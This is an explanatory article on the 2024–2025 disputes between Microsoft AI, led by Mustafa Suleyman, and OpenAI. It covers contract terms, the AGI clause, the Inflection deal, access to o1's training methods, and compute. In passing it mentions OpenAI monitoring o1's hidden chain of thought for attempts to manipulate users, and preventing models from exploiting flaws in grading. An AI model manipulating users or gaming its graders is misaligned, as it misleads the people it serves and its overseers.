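# Disputes between Mustafa Suleyman's Microsoft AI and OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

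## The partnership and why Microsoft hired Suleyman

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft has been its largest investor since 2019. In March 2024 Microsoft set up a division called Microsoft AI (MAI) and put Mustafa Suleyman, until then the head of a competing start-up, in charge of it. Over the next eighteen months the two companies quarrelled about how much OpenAI had to explain about the workings of o1, its first "reasoning" model. They also quarrelled about their contract and about compute, the chips and data-center capacity that AI models need. They signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025.

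Most of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from anonymous sources who talked to reporters. *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability*, a New York Times article by Metz, Isaac and Griffith (2024), drew on interviews with 19 people familiar with the relationship. The official version comes from company announcements and a few on-record remarks. Sworn evidence comes from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. Transcripts of depositions (pretrial questioning under oath) became public first, and live testimony followed in spring 2026, when the case went to trial in Oakland, California. The emails, board memos and depositions from the case are better evidence than anonymous accounts, but Musk's side chose many of the exhibits. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the documents, described them as a partial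 record selected to support his claims. The evidence is also limited because, according to Quartz, the case centered on whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a charity, so witnesses had little reason to say much about Suleyman.

### The bargain

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that capped investors' profits, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. According to GeekWire, Microsoft received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial license to its technology. It also gained what amounted to a veto over "Major Decisions", such as a change in the company's structure, because these needed approval from investors who had supplied a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of it.

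The deal gave OpenAI money and computing power. Within six months, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, according to GeekWire's report on the trial testimony of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Microsoft knew from the start that it was choosing to rely on another company. Scott had told its board in June 2019 that Google was ahead and that building Microsoft's own program would be "time-consuming and risky", while Bill Gates, according to chief executive Satya Nadella, was "wanting us to just do our own".

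A second investment of up to $2 billion followed in March 2021, and the companies kept it quiet until January 2023, when Microsoft announced a third, of $10 billion. Much of the $10 billion came as cloud computing purchases rather than cash, according to Goldman's *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* (2024). *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, calls this pattern "circular spending", in which the investor's money comes back to it as payment for servers. In 2023 the companies also reaffirmed that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, would be the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's research and products.

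Microsoft's contract gave it intellectual property (IP) rights to see and use OpenAI's models, code and methods. These rights mattered as much as the servers. In November 2023 Nadella claimed that if OpenAI vanished overnight, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". It is harder to see how such rights work in practice. The FTC staff studied three partnerships (Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic) but did not say which company had written what. One company described engineers placed inside the partner firm as "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. One of the cloud companies called its partnership a bridge until its own model was competitive. That description would fit Microsoft well, but the company could equally be Amazon or Google.

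OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to the technology news site The Information. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes a separate schedule for any profits, based on documents that Fortune had seen. Once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. Its share would then drop to 49% until it had earned a profit of $92 billion. Other investors and employees could earn about $150 billion, and after that everything would revert to the nonprofit. OpenAI, which was on course to lose more than $500 million in 2022, would have to make about $17 billion in profit to repay Microsoft, and roughly another $188 billion before Microsoft reached its cap.

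Court evidence later confirmed the $92 billion figure, which appears in a January 2023 memo to the board from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. GeekWire reported a footnote under which the figure would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. Nadella accepted the numbers on the stand and added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

### The AGI clause

One term of the contract, concerning artificial general intelligence (AGI), could end much of this arrangement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI announced the first Microsoft investment in 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Willison (2026), traces the clause back to that phrase.

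Under the original clause, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, on which Microsoft had no seat, would decide whether the company had attained AGI. Any AGI system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", in OpenAI's words, quoted by Goldman. Willison takes this to mean that Microsoft would have lost all its commercial rights in OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's wording supports a narrower reading, in which Microsoft would have lost rights to the AGI system and whatever came after it but kept its license to older models. Even that loss would have been severe, because a company that sells AI products can't rely on old models for long.

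The idea was to keep a world-changing technology out of the hands of a single profit-seeking company. At the time, "everyone laughed at" it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarized reporting by The Information. The obvious flaw was that nobody had said how the board would recognize AGI.

The $10 billion deal of 2023 added a second test, "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, OpenAI's board would have to find that its AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled, even if OpenAI had not yet earned them. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end only after Microsoft approved the method behind the board's finding, so Microsoft could delay the process by objecting to the board's calculations.

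Press accounts give two figures for the profit in this test, which differ mostly because they count different investors' profits. The $92 billion is the cap on Microsoft's profit alone. The other figure, about $100 billion, comes from documents OpenAI gave to investors, which The Information reported on in December 2024. It covers the earliest investors together, and The Deep View, working from the same report, put Microsoft's part at $93 billion. That leaves about $7 billion for the other early backers. This is too little to include the $150 billion that Kahn found for other investors and employees, so the test presumably ignored most of them. There is no published explanation for the $1 billion difference between the two Microsoft figures.

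The common summary, "AGI means $100 billion in profit", is probably too simple. If the investors must be able to *receive* that much, OpenAI would have to make about twice as much under the profit split described above. The threshold also seems to have changed, since The Decoder noted that Microsoft's figure had risen since 2023, as one would expect from Smith's footnote. At least one account also left out the word "capable". The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* said the systems must actually generate the returns, which would have put AGI many years away for a company that expected no annual profit before 2029.

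Accounts conflict more seriously over what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI declared AGI. A source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that was right, the clause threatened Microsoft's exclusivity and its position after 2030 more than its immediate access. According to other accounts, including GeekWire's reading of the court filings, a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Without the full text of the contract, it's hard to say which is right. Either way, OpenAI's board had sole power to declare AGI until the October 2025 agreement brought in an independent panel.

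### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

Nadella was worried about depending on OpenAI before ChatGPT existed. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the further $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM took the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, then a small supplier, which went on to outgrow it. Musk's lawyer produced the email at the trial in May 2026, and GeekWire reported it along with Nadella's explanation. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he testified, and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He had therefore wanted to secure access to the IP while continuing to build Microsoft's own knowledge.

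The second half of that plan was difficult because chips that went to OpenAI were unavailable to Microsoft's own AI teams. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself. Microsoft had also committed far more than the $13 billion. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that its total spending related to OpenAI, including data centers and hosting, would reach "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026, according to GeekWire.

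Nadella testified as the head of a defendant company, and Microsoft had an interest in looking like a partner that had taken a frightening risk. The email is stronger evidence because he wrote it to colleagues four years earlier.

At noon on Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had not consulted Microsoft. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Exhibits that GeekWire read show that by Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could take in Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, mostly to match the pay and shares they would leave behind. On Sunday night Nadella said publicly that he would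 hire Altman. The exhibits also show that on Tuesday, while Altman negotiated his return, Nadella, Scott and Smith vetted candidates for a new board by text message. Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about one of them. OpenAI announced that night that Altman was coming back.

Microsoft had no say in whether the crisis started, though it had considerable influence once it was under way. The board that had given Microsoft 15 minutes' warning could also declare that AGI had been achieved. Nadella said in a podcast interview during the crisis that Microsoft would never again "get surprised like this", and he was still scathing about the episode in court in 2026, as Courthouse News reported in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

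Nadella seems to have reacted the same way in private. Five people who knew of his comments told Metz and colleagues that Altman's firing had shocked and concerned him. Four people familiar with the funding talks said that Altman had asked for billions more dollars that autumn, and that Nadella was willing at first but Microsoft reconsidered after the ouster. These accounts are anonymous, but they agree with Nadella's on-the-record statements and with Microsoft's hiring of Suleyman four months later.

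### The Inflection deal

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of Inflection AI, along with most of the start-up's 70 employees. Inflection, which investors had valued at $4 billion, built its own language models and competed with OpenAI. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued with a much smaller staff and planned to sell to businesses.

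Outlets agree that Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million but differ on what the money was for. Reuters, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, cited one source, who said a cash payment let Microsoft use Inflection's models and hire its staff. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) also relied on one person, who said the money was "largely to license" software. Daily Maverick (2024) split the sum into $620 million for the license and around $30 million for a waiver of any legal rights over the mass hiring. Metz and colleagues wrote that Microsoft had paid at least $650 million to hire most of the staff.

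The best-supported account is Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*, because both companies confirmed its main figures of $620 million for a nonexclusive right to sell access to Inflection's model through Azure and $33 million for the waiver. According to an internal document, Inflection expected to spend $380 million of this on buying out shareholders. First-round investors were to get $1.50 per dollar invested, and those who joined in June 2023 were to get $1.10. The headline figure of more than $1 billion comes from a single insider, who added in the pay packages of Suleyman and his colleagues, which neither company would disclose.

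Formally, Microsoft bought a license from Inflection. It is unlikely to have wanted the license for its own sake, because it could already use OpenAI's models and the Inflection license wasn't exclusive. More than half of the money was due to go to the shareholders of a company whose staff had just left, which looks a lot like the price of an acquisition. Microsoft gained a team that had trained large models from scratch, under a chief executive who did not answer to OpenAI's board.

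Suleyman arrived with two jobs. The public one was to run Microsoft's consumer AI products, which his group built on OpenAI's software. The other was to lead the effort to build technology that would replace OpenAI's services, according to two people familiar with Microsoft's plans who spoke to Metz and colleagues in October 2024. The Information had lent this some support in May, when it reported that he was overseeing a large in-house model meant to compete with OpenAI's. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI reportedly barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030, which limited how far he could take the second job.

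People at OpenAI had reason to see Suleyman as a rival before he joined Microsoft. He had co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought, and OpenAI was founded out of fear of DeepMind. Kahn describes a dinner in July 2015 at which Altman, Musk and others discussed starting a competing lab to keep Google from gaining a monopoly on AGI. Suleyman later ran Inflection, which competed with OpenAI. Now he worked for OpenAI's largest investor, which had a contractual claim to see how OpenAI's models were made.

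## The dispute over access to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model

Three months after Suleyman joined Microsoft, the news site Semafor reported that he was looking at the secret algorithms behind OpenAI models like GPT-4. Microsoft's IP rights allowed him to do so. The 14 June article, *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (Albergotti, 2024), relied on people familiar with the matter. Microsoft, OpenAI and Suleyman all declined to comment.

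People at both companies told Albergotti that these rights let Microsoft see OpenAI's products once they had launched, but not experimental research that was still far from the market. In practice, Microsoft often saw new models long before the public did, because the two companies worked together to bring each product to a mass market. Some of its engineers had also needed detailed knowledge of OpenAI's algorithms to build the computers that trained them. Microsoft's everyday access was therefore wider than its formal rights as these sources described them, and the additional access depended on goodwill.

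Some people at OpenAI bristled at the arrangement once Suleyman was on Microsoft's side of it. Albergotti gathered from talking to people there that the company was not too nervous, because AI was moving so fast that anything Microsoft saw would soon be obsolete. He added that OpenAI could hold back its newest research if relations worsened. By that autumn Suleyman was complaining of similar withholding, but about a model that OpenAI was releasing to the public.

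### Why the documentation mattered

OpenAI released an early version of o1, called o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company called the model Strawberry internally, according to Fortune (2024). Like later reasoning models, o1 works through a problem in intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers had already known for a couple of years that language models did better on hard questions when users told them to write out their steps.

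The training was new. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) described using large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI wrote that o1 learned this way to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed.

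The gains were large for a single release, though later models have surpassed o1's scores. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The full version of o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

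OpenAI also found that o1's scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning during training and with more time to think when answering. Anyone who runs the model can give it more time to think, but only someone who knows how to do the training can benefit from more reinforcement learning.

This is why documentation mattered more to Suleyman's team than use of the model. To build something like o1, engineers would want to know which problems OpenAI had trained it on, how OpenAI graded the answers and stopped the model from exploiting flaws in the grading, and which experiments had failed. OpenAI's announcement contained none of this. With the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the code to run them, Microsoft could sell o1 to its customers, but its engineers would still have to guess how to train a successor.

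It also weakens the argument that whatever Microsoft saw would quickly become obsolete, because a training method can carry over to later models even if the original model is out of date within months. Still, OpenAI's lead lasted only some months, as the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. A delay of even a few weeks therefore mattered to Microsoft.

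In its credits for o1, OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Azure team for designing and managing training infrastructure, and its Bing and safety teams for helping with safe deployment. Suleyman's complaint was about the development of the model between those two stages.

### Four accounts of an angry exchange

Metz and colleagues, in The New York Times, gave the first public account of a confrontation in October 2024. According to the passage quoted in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*, some OpenAI staff had complained that Suleyman yelled at an OpenAI employee on a recent video call because he thought the company was too slow to deliver new technology to Microsoft.

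The following March, The Information identified the technology as o1. Its reporter, Aaron Holmes, wrote that on a video call between senior leaders of both companies "last fall", Suleyman wanted OpenAI's staff to explain how the model worked. He was "peeved" that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it had made o1 think before answering.

Two more accounts of the outburst appeared in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Suleyman had directed his anger at OpenAI's lawyers, with Murati present. *Microsoft's Big AI Hire Can't Match OpenAI* (Dotan and Renbarger, 2025), an article for the newsletter Newcomer, placed the outburst in the period when OpenAI was building o3, the successor to o1. Dotan had just spent two years covering Microsoft for the Journal.

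| Account | Date of the exchange | Setting | Target | Complaint | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, October 2024 | "Recent" | Video call | An OpenAI employee | New technology arriving too slowly | Two people familiar with the call |
| The Information, March 2025 | Fall 2024 | Video call between senior leaders | OpenAI staff | No documentation of how o1 reasons | One person present, two Microsoft employees briefed on it |
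| The Wall Street Journal, April 2025 | While Murati was at OpenAI | Meeting with Murati present | OpenAI's lawyers | Slow handover of the Strawberry code | Unnamed |
| Dotan and Renbarger, April 2025 | 2024, during work on o3 | Not specified | OpenAI's senior staff | Too little access to the reasoning model | Unnamed; Dotan called it "widely reported" |

These accounts could all describe the same event. The best check is the date Murati announced her departure, 25 September 2024, thirteen days after the release of o1-preview. If she attended as chief technology officer, the exchange happened before then or, if she stayed on to hand over her work, very soon afterwards. A call in fall 2024 about OpenAI's "latest model, o1" fits the same two weeks. Metz and colleagues could fairly describe a call in late September as recent when they published in October.

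The different targets are only weak evidence that the accounts describe different incidents. A call between senior leaders about one company's obligations to another might well include both lawyers and technical staff, and people tend to remember differently who the target was. The mention of o3 is harder to explain. OpenAI announced that model in December 2024, so it was probably working on it in September, and Dotan may have meant it only as a rough date. He was clearly writing about the incident that other outlets had covered.

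The most likely explanation is one memorable call in the second half of September, but it was probably not the only argument. The Decoder, summarizing a later report by The Information, wrote that Suleyman complained for weeks and took his frustration directly to Murati. The Journal may therefore have described a different conversation from the one in the Times. Its account is the hardest to reconcile with the others, but it would also be the most informative, because an argument with lawyers is usually about a contract.

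The four reports of the incident seem to draw on sources from both companies, which makes them stronger evidence than if reporters had all heard the story from the same few people. The Times account began with complaints by OpenAI's staff. The Information cited someone who was present and "two other Microsoft employees", which implies that the first person worked at Microsoft too. So it is fairly safe to believe that Suleyman lost patience with OpenAI over access to its technology.

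How badly Suleyman behaved is less certain. The people who said he "yelled" had a grievance, and Dotan sensed that OpenAI didn't mind the story being public. He thought there was bad feeling on both sides and that it was not entirely fair to blame Suleyman. He also recalled a Wall Street Journal report that Google had taken some management responsibilities away from Suleyman after complaints about how he treated staff. That history makes the story more believable, though it would also help an exaggerated version spread.

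### The case for each company

Microsoft complained about more than one missing document. The Journal reported that OpenAI was slow to hand over the Strawberry code. According to The Decoder's summary of another report, OpenAI also shared information selectively, so Microsoft's teams had trouble understanding techniques such as chain of thought, and Suleyman argued that OpenAI was failing to meet its contractual obligations. That report appears to be *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, by Holmes and two other reporters at The Information. It adds detail to Holmes's March 2025 article but is not really independent confirmation of it.

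If the facts are right, Microsoft had good reason to object. A model that Microsoft could run but not understand would do little for Nadella's plan to keep building the company's own knowledge. Microsoft would also find it hard to challenge selective sharing, because its engineers could not easily request documents they did not know existed.

OpenAI's side reportedly explained that it needed time to understand the model itself. OpenAI's own announcement gives this some support. It said that the constraints on scaling up this kind of training differed substantially from those on earlier methods, and that OpenAI was "continuing to investigate them". If OpenAI was still working out why the method succeeded, it may have had no clear account to give Microsoft. The explanation is less convincing for the code, which OpenAI could have copied to Microsoft without fully understanding the resulting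 model.

According to the passage that Thurrott quotes from the Times, some OpenAI employees were also upset after Microsoft engineers downloaded important OpenAI software without following the procedures the two companies had agreed on. The article did not identify the software or link the engineers to Suleyman. If this account is accurate, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to be more careful about what it released and to whom. But the agreed procedures also imply that Microsoft was entitled to at least some of OpenAI's software, so the complaint was about how Microsoft took it.

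Rivalry probably also contributed to the dispute. The Times reported that some OpenAI executives and employees, including Altman, were angry that Suleyman was at Microsoft. Anything OpenAI explained to him would help Microsoft build its own models. OpenAI's reluctance was understandable, but this would be a weak defense if the contract required disclosure, since Microsoft was free to choose who ran its AI division.

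OpenAI published its reasons for hiding o1's raw chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary that the model generated. It hoped to monitor the raw text for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. The company argued that this required unaltered text, so it could not train the model to make its reasoning polite or compliant with policy, and it did not want to show the public such unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning. Developers who used o1 through OpenAI's programming interface had to pay for the hidden text even though they could not read it.

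These reasons don't settle what OpenAI owed Microsoft. The worry about unfiltered text concerned showing it to the public, and a business partner with confidentiality obligations could see it without anyone publishing it. Competitive advantage is more relevant to the dispute, because Suleyman's team was a competitor. But a company's freedom to decide what it shows customers doesn't release it from a promise to an investor. The raw chain of thought is also different from the documentation Suleyman wanted, which would have explained how OpenAI trained o1 to produce that text. o1 produces the chain of thought when it runs, so a company running the model on its own servers could in principle read it.

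### What the contract covered

Each side's case depends on whether the contract entitled Microsoft to OpenAI's methods as well as its models and code, and if so, from when. The companies have not published the full terms, and there is no public sign that Microsoft took its complaint to court, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence.

Albergotti's sources support OpenAI on timing. If Microsoft's rights began only when a product launched, OpenAI had no obligation to Microsoft over Strawberry before 12 September 2024. OpenAI could argue that the rights did not apply until December, when it released the full o1, because the September release was only a preview. Its case would have been stronger if Suleyman was actually asking about o3. Microsoft could reply that o1-preview was a product on sale to the public, and that the techniques behind it were no longer experimental research far from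 the market.

The evidence on methods leans toward Microsoft. Nadella claimed in 2023 that Microsoft could keep innovating without OpenAI. This implies rights to more than finished models, which a company could keep selling but would struggle to improve on. He had an incentive to overstate those rights, though, because he was reassuring customers and investors at the time. OpenAI (2025) announced that under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to research, defined as confidential methods and separate from weights and code, would "remain" for a limited period. The word "remain" suggests that Microsoft already had such rights, but it is only one word in a summary that the companies wrote a year after the quarrel, and it does not show when OpenAI had to hand anything over.

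Even if Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's methods, that would not settle how much help OpenAI had to give. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's IP but no control over the company, according to *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026), which cited the Journal. He had a legal reason to stress this distinction, because Musk's lawyers were trying to show that Microsoft had too much influence. The distinction also matters to the o1 dispute, because a right to inspect a training program does not obviously include a right to have OpenAI's staff explain it on a video call or write new documentation. OpenAI might have delivered every file on a list and still left Microsoft's engineers unable to reproduce o1.

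Microsoft therefore probably had some claim to know how OpenAI trained o1. OpenAI's best defense was that the claim was premature, or that it did not require OpenAI to teach a competitor. Suleyman's accusation of breach may have been correct, but the public evidence does not establish it.

### What Suleyman said publicly

Suleyman was much milder in public. In a December 2024 interview with Patel for The Verge, *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web*, he said, "Every partnership has tension. It's healthy and natural." He said Microsoft received models and IP from OpenAI, which received compute and funding in return. He also said that things could be "brittle" when a company grew as fast as OpenAI had, but that the two would "win together".

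Suleyman's remark about tension is limited evidence about the o1 dispute, because Patel had not asked about o1 or the video call. He had asked whether Microsoft felt torn between using its data centers to build its own models and selling that capacity to someone else. Suleyman confirmed that there was friction, but he neither admitted nor denied shouting at anyone. His description of the bargain shows that he considered IP part of what Microsoft was getting, although he did not say whether it included training methods.

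Suleyman took the same position the following August, telling Semafor that the goal was to "deepen the partnership" (*Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*). He was a little franker in June 2026, seven months after the companies had signed their new agreement. In The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he acknowledged that the relationship had been through "lots of ups and downs". He said Microsoft could not remain "just a recipient of somebody else's IP" that it slightly modified for its own products.

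## The dispute over computing power and the contract

While Suleyman was pressing OpenAI to explain its methods, OpenAI wanted more money and chips from Microsoft. In the fall of 2023 Altman had asked Nadella to invest billions of dollars more, and the two chief executives and their negotiators also handled the later dispute over the contract. The main press accounts of those talks do not describe Suleyman as taking part, but he had a large stake in the outcome because his division needed the same scarce hardware as OpenAI.

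### OpenAI's complaint

OpenAI had agreed to buy its computing power only from Microsoft, so it could not go to another supplier if Microsoft refused a request. Metz and colleagues wrote that in the months after OpenAI's board briefly ousted Altman in November 2023, OpenAI kept asking for more money and computing power, but Microsoft "wouldn't budge."

The New York Times saw documents in which OpenAI expected to spend at least $5.4 billion on computing in 2024, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?* That was more than the $5 billion it expected to lose that year. It expected computing to cost $37.5 billion a year by 2029. Three people familiar with the relationship said OpenAI's employees complained that Microsoft was not providing enough computing power. According to two people, some employees said Microsoft would be to blame if another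 company was first to build AI that matched the human brain.

OpenAI's requests for money and for computing power overlapped. Much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment had come as cloud computing, and OpenAI, which was losing $5 billion a year, could not easily pay cash for a much bigger share of Azure. Its request for more servers was therefore largely a request for Microsoft to invest again. Microsoft could have refused because it thought the investment too risky, even if it had chips to spare.

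Microsoft continued to support OpenAI. It took part in the $6.6 billion round that OpenAI closed in October 2024, and Scott said that Microsoft had continued to invest "at many discrete points in the partnership". Altman gave Metz and colleagues a statement praising the "vast compute resources" that Microsoft had provided. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had enough computing power, because Altman was unlikely to criticize his main supplier in print.

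### Microsoft's case and the cost to Suleyman's division

Microsoft could reply that it was already supplying OpenAI at the expense of its own AI work. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, which supports this reply. But he was explaining the decision to invest in OpenAI, which Microsoft made before the requests it turned down in 2024. His testimony is good evidence that hardware was scarce when Microsoft invested, but it does not establish that scarcity caused the later refusals.

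In November 2025, Nadella told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Microsoft had increased the training capacity for OpenAI's models tenfold every 18 months. He said Microsoft meant to keep up this pace, although it also had to serve finished models to customers around the world.

This was a serious problem for a division trying to train rival models. A laboratory needs chips to train a finished model, and spare capacity to test training methods in experiments, most of which never turn into a product. Suleyman's team was short of OpenAI's documentation, and without plenty of chips it would have had trouble working out the same methods itself.

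OpenAI was only part of the reason. Suleyman was competing with OpenAI for chips, but Nadella decided how to divide them. Nadella said on the same podcast that MAI had trained its text model on only about 15,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and that the model was very small. Because Microsoft could already use OpenAI's GPT models, he said, the last thing he wanted was to use computing power on work that was "just duplicative". In *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (Stratechery, 2026), he described three demands on Microsoft's capacity: its cloud customers, its own applications, and research computing for the MAI models.

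### How exclusivity loosened

Microsoft agreed to the first exception in June 2024. Oracle (2024) announced it would provide additional capacity for OpenAI, and Altman said Oracle's cloud would "extend Azure's platform". Microsoft remained involved by supplying the software that ran Oracle's computers. Two people familiar with the deal told the Times that it was worth roughly $10 billion.

Despite the price, the exception was limited. OpenAI clarified that it would use Oracle's machines for inference (running finished models for users) and "other needs", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds AI capacity in the Oracle Cloud*. OpenAI would still use supercomputers built with Microsoft to pre-train all its frontier models, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.

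In December 2024 OpenAI asked Microsoft to let it obtain another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, according to Windows Central's *There are people inside both companies that hate this thing*, which drew on a report by The Information. That is about the output of four large nuclear reactors. In the second half of 2024, however, Microsoft stopped work on some data-center sites and gave up others it had planned to lease. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, raised this with Nadella on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Nadella accepted that there had been a pause.

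The larger change came on 21 January 2025, when OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centers. On the same day, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere, but Microsoft would get the first chance to supply it. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". Seven months earlier, OpenAI had said this work would remain on Microsoft's machines.

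In return, Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's IP, the revenue sharing and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the interface through which developers use its models) until 2030. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy Azure services.

OpenAI soon used its new freedom to sign deals worth billions with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and in May 2025 it finalized an agreement with Google's cloud business, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps Google in unprecedented cloud deal despite AI rivalry, sources say* (2025). One source said OpenAI and Google had discussed a deal for months but that OpenAI's lock-in with Microsoft had blocked it. If so, exclusivity had kept OpenAI from a willing seller, as OpenAI's side had complained. However, Google's finance chief had told analysts in April that the company could not meet all of its cloud customers' demand.

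### Whether Microsoft could have supplied more

The answer probably differs between the chips OpenAI wanted immediately and the data centers it would need several years later. AI chips were scarce in early 2024, and Microsoft could not have produced a second supercomputer at short notice. It had much more choice about what to build for 2026 and beyond.

The best outside evidence on that choice is a note of 26 March 2025 from the investment bank TD Cowen, quoted in Computer Weekly. The bank's analysts wrote that Microsoft had "walked away from +2GW" of capacity that it had been in the process of leasing over the previous six months. They thought the main reason was a decision "to not support incremental OpenAI training workloads". Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reported that the analysts also saw an oversupply relative to Microsoft's current forecast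 of demand. The two explanations are compatible, because capacity intended for OpenAI becomes surplus once Microsoft decides not to host the extra work.

It is less clear which company moved first. A month earlier, the same analysts had attributed the pullback to OpenAI shifting toward Oracle and other partners, according to Fortune's *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (2025). Microsoft declined to comment on TD Cowen's note and repeated that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centers that fiscal year.

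Nadella later came close to confirming the March version. "We didn't want to just be a hoster for one company," he told the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected OpenAI to run its own data centers eventually, which would leave Microsoft with an enormous business built around a departing customer. He also wanted to avoid filling too many buildings with a single generation of chips, and to have capacity in places such as Europe and India, where rules can require companies to store data locally. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, reportedly worried that servers built for OpenAI might never turn a profit. Windows Central reported that OpenAI planned to spend $115 billion before it became profitable in 2029, about $80 billion more than it had first projected.

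Before the pause, Dylan Patel expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. Afterward, he expected about nine and a half. He said that Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had taken over some of the sites Microsoft let go. Those sites were evidently usable, so it is hard to argue that Microsoft could not have built more.

Nadella had a motive to describe the slowdown in building as strategy, since a chief executive would rather say he chose to stop than admit he misjudged demand. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* called the episode a "fumble", and by late 2025 Microsoft was renting capacity from smaller cloud companies. In 2026 Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft was "supply-constrained" and was turning some business away. But even if he misjudged demand, Microsoft slowed down by choice.

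Microsoft was therefore probably unable to meet all of OpenAI's immediate computing needs in early 2024, and later unwilling to meet all of its long-term needs. That unwillingness was a reasonable business decision, but it was harder to defend while Microsoft held an exclusive right to supply OpenAI, so OpenAI's complaint is strongest for the fourteen months between Altman's ouster and January 2025, even allowing for the Oracle exception. After that, OpenAI could and did buy computing power from other suppliers.

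### The standoff of mid-2025

OpenAI also wanted to convert its profit-capped subsidiary into a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, so that it could raise more money and eventually sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025), OpenAI had promised recent investors this change but needed Microsoft's approval to make it.

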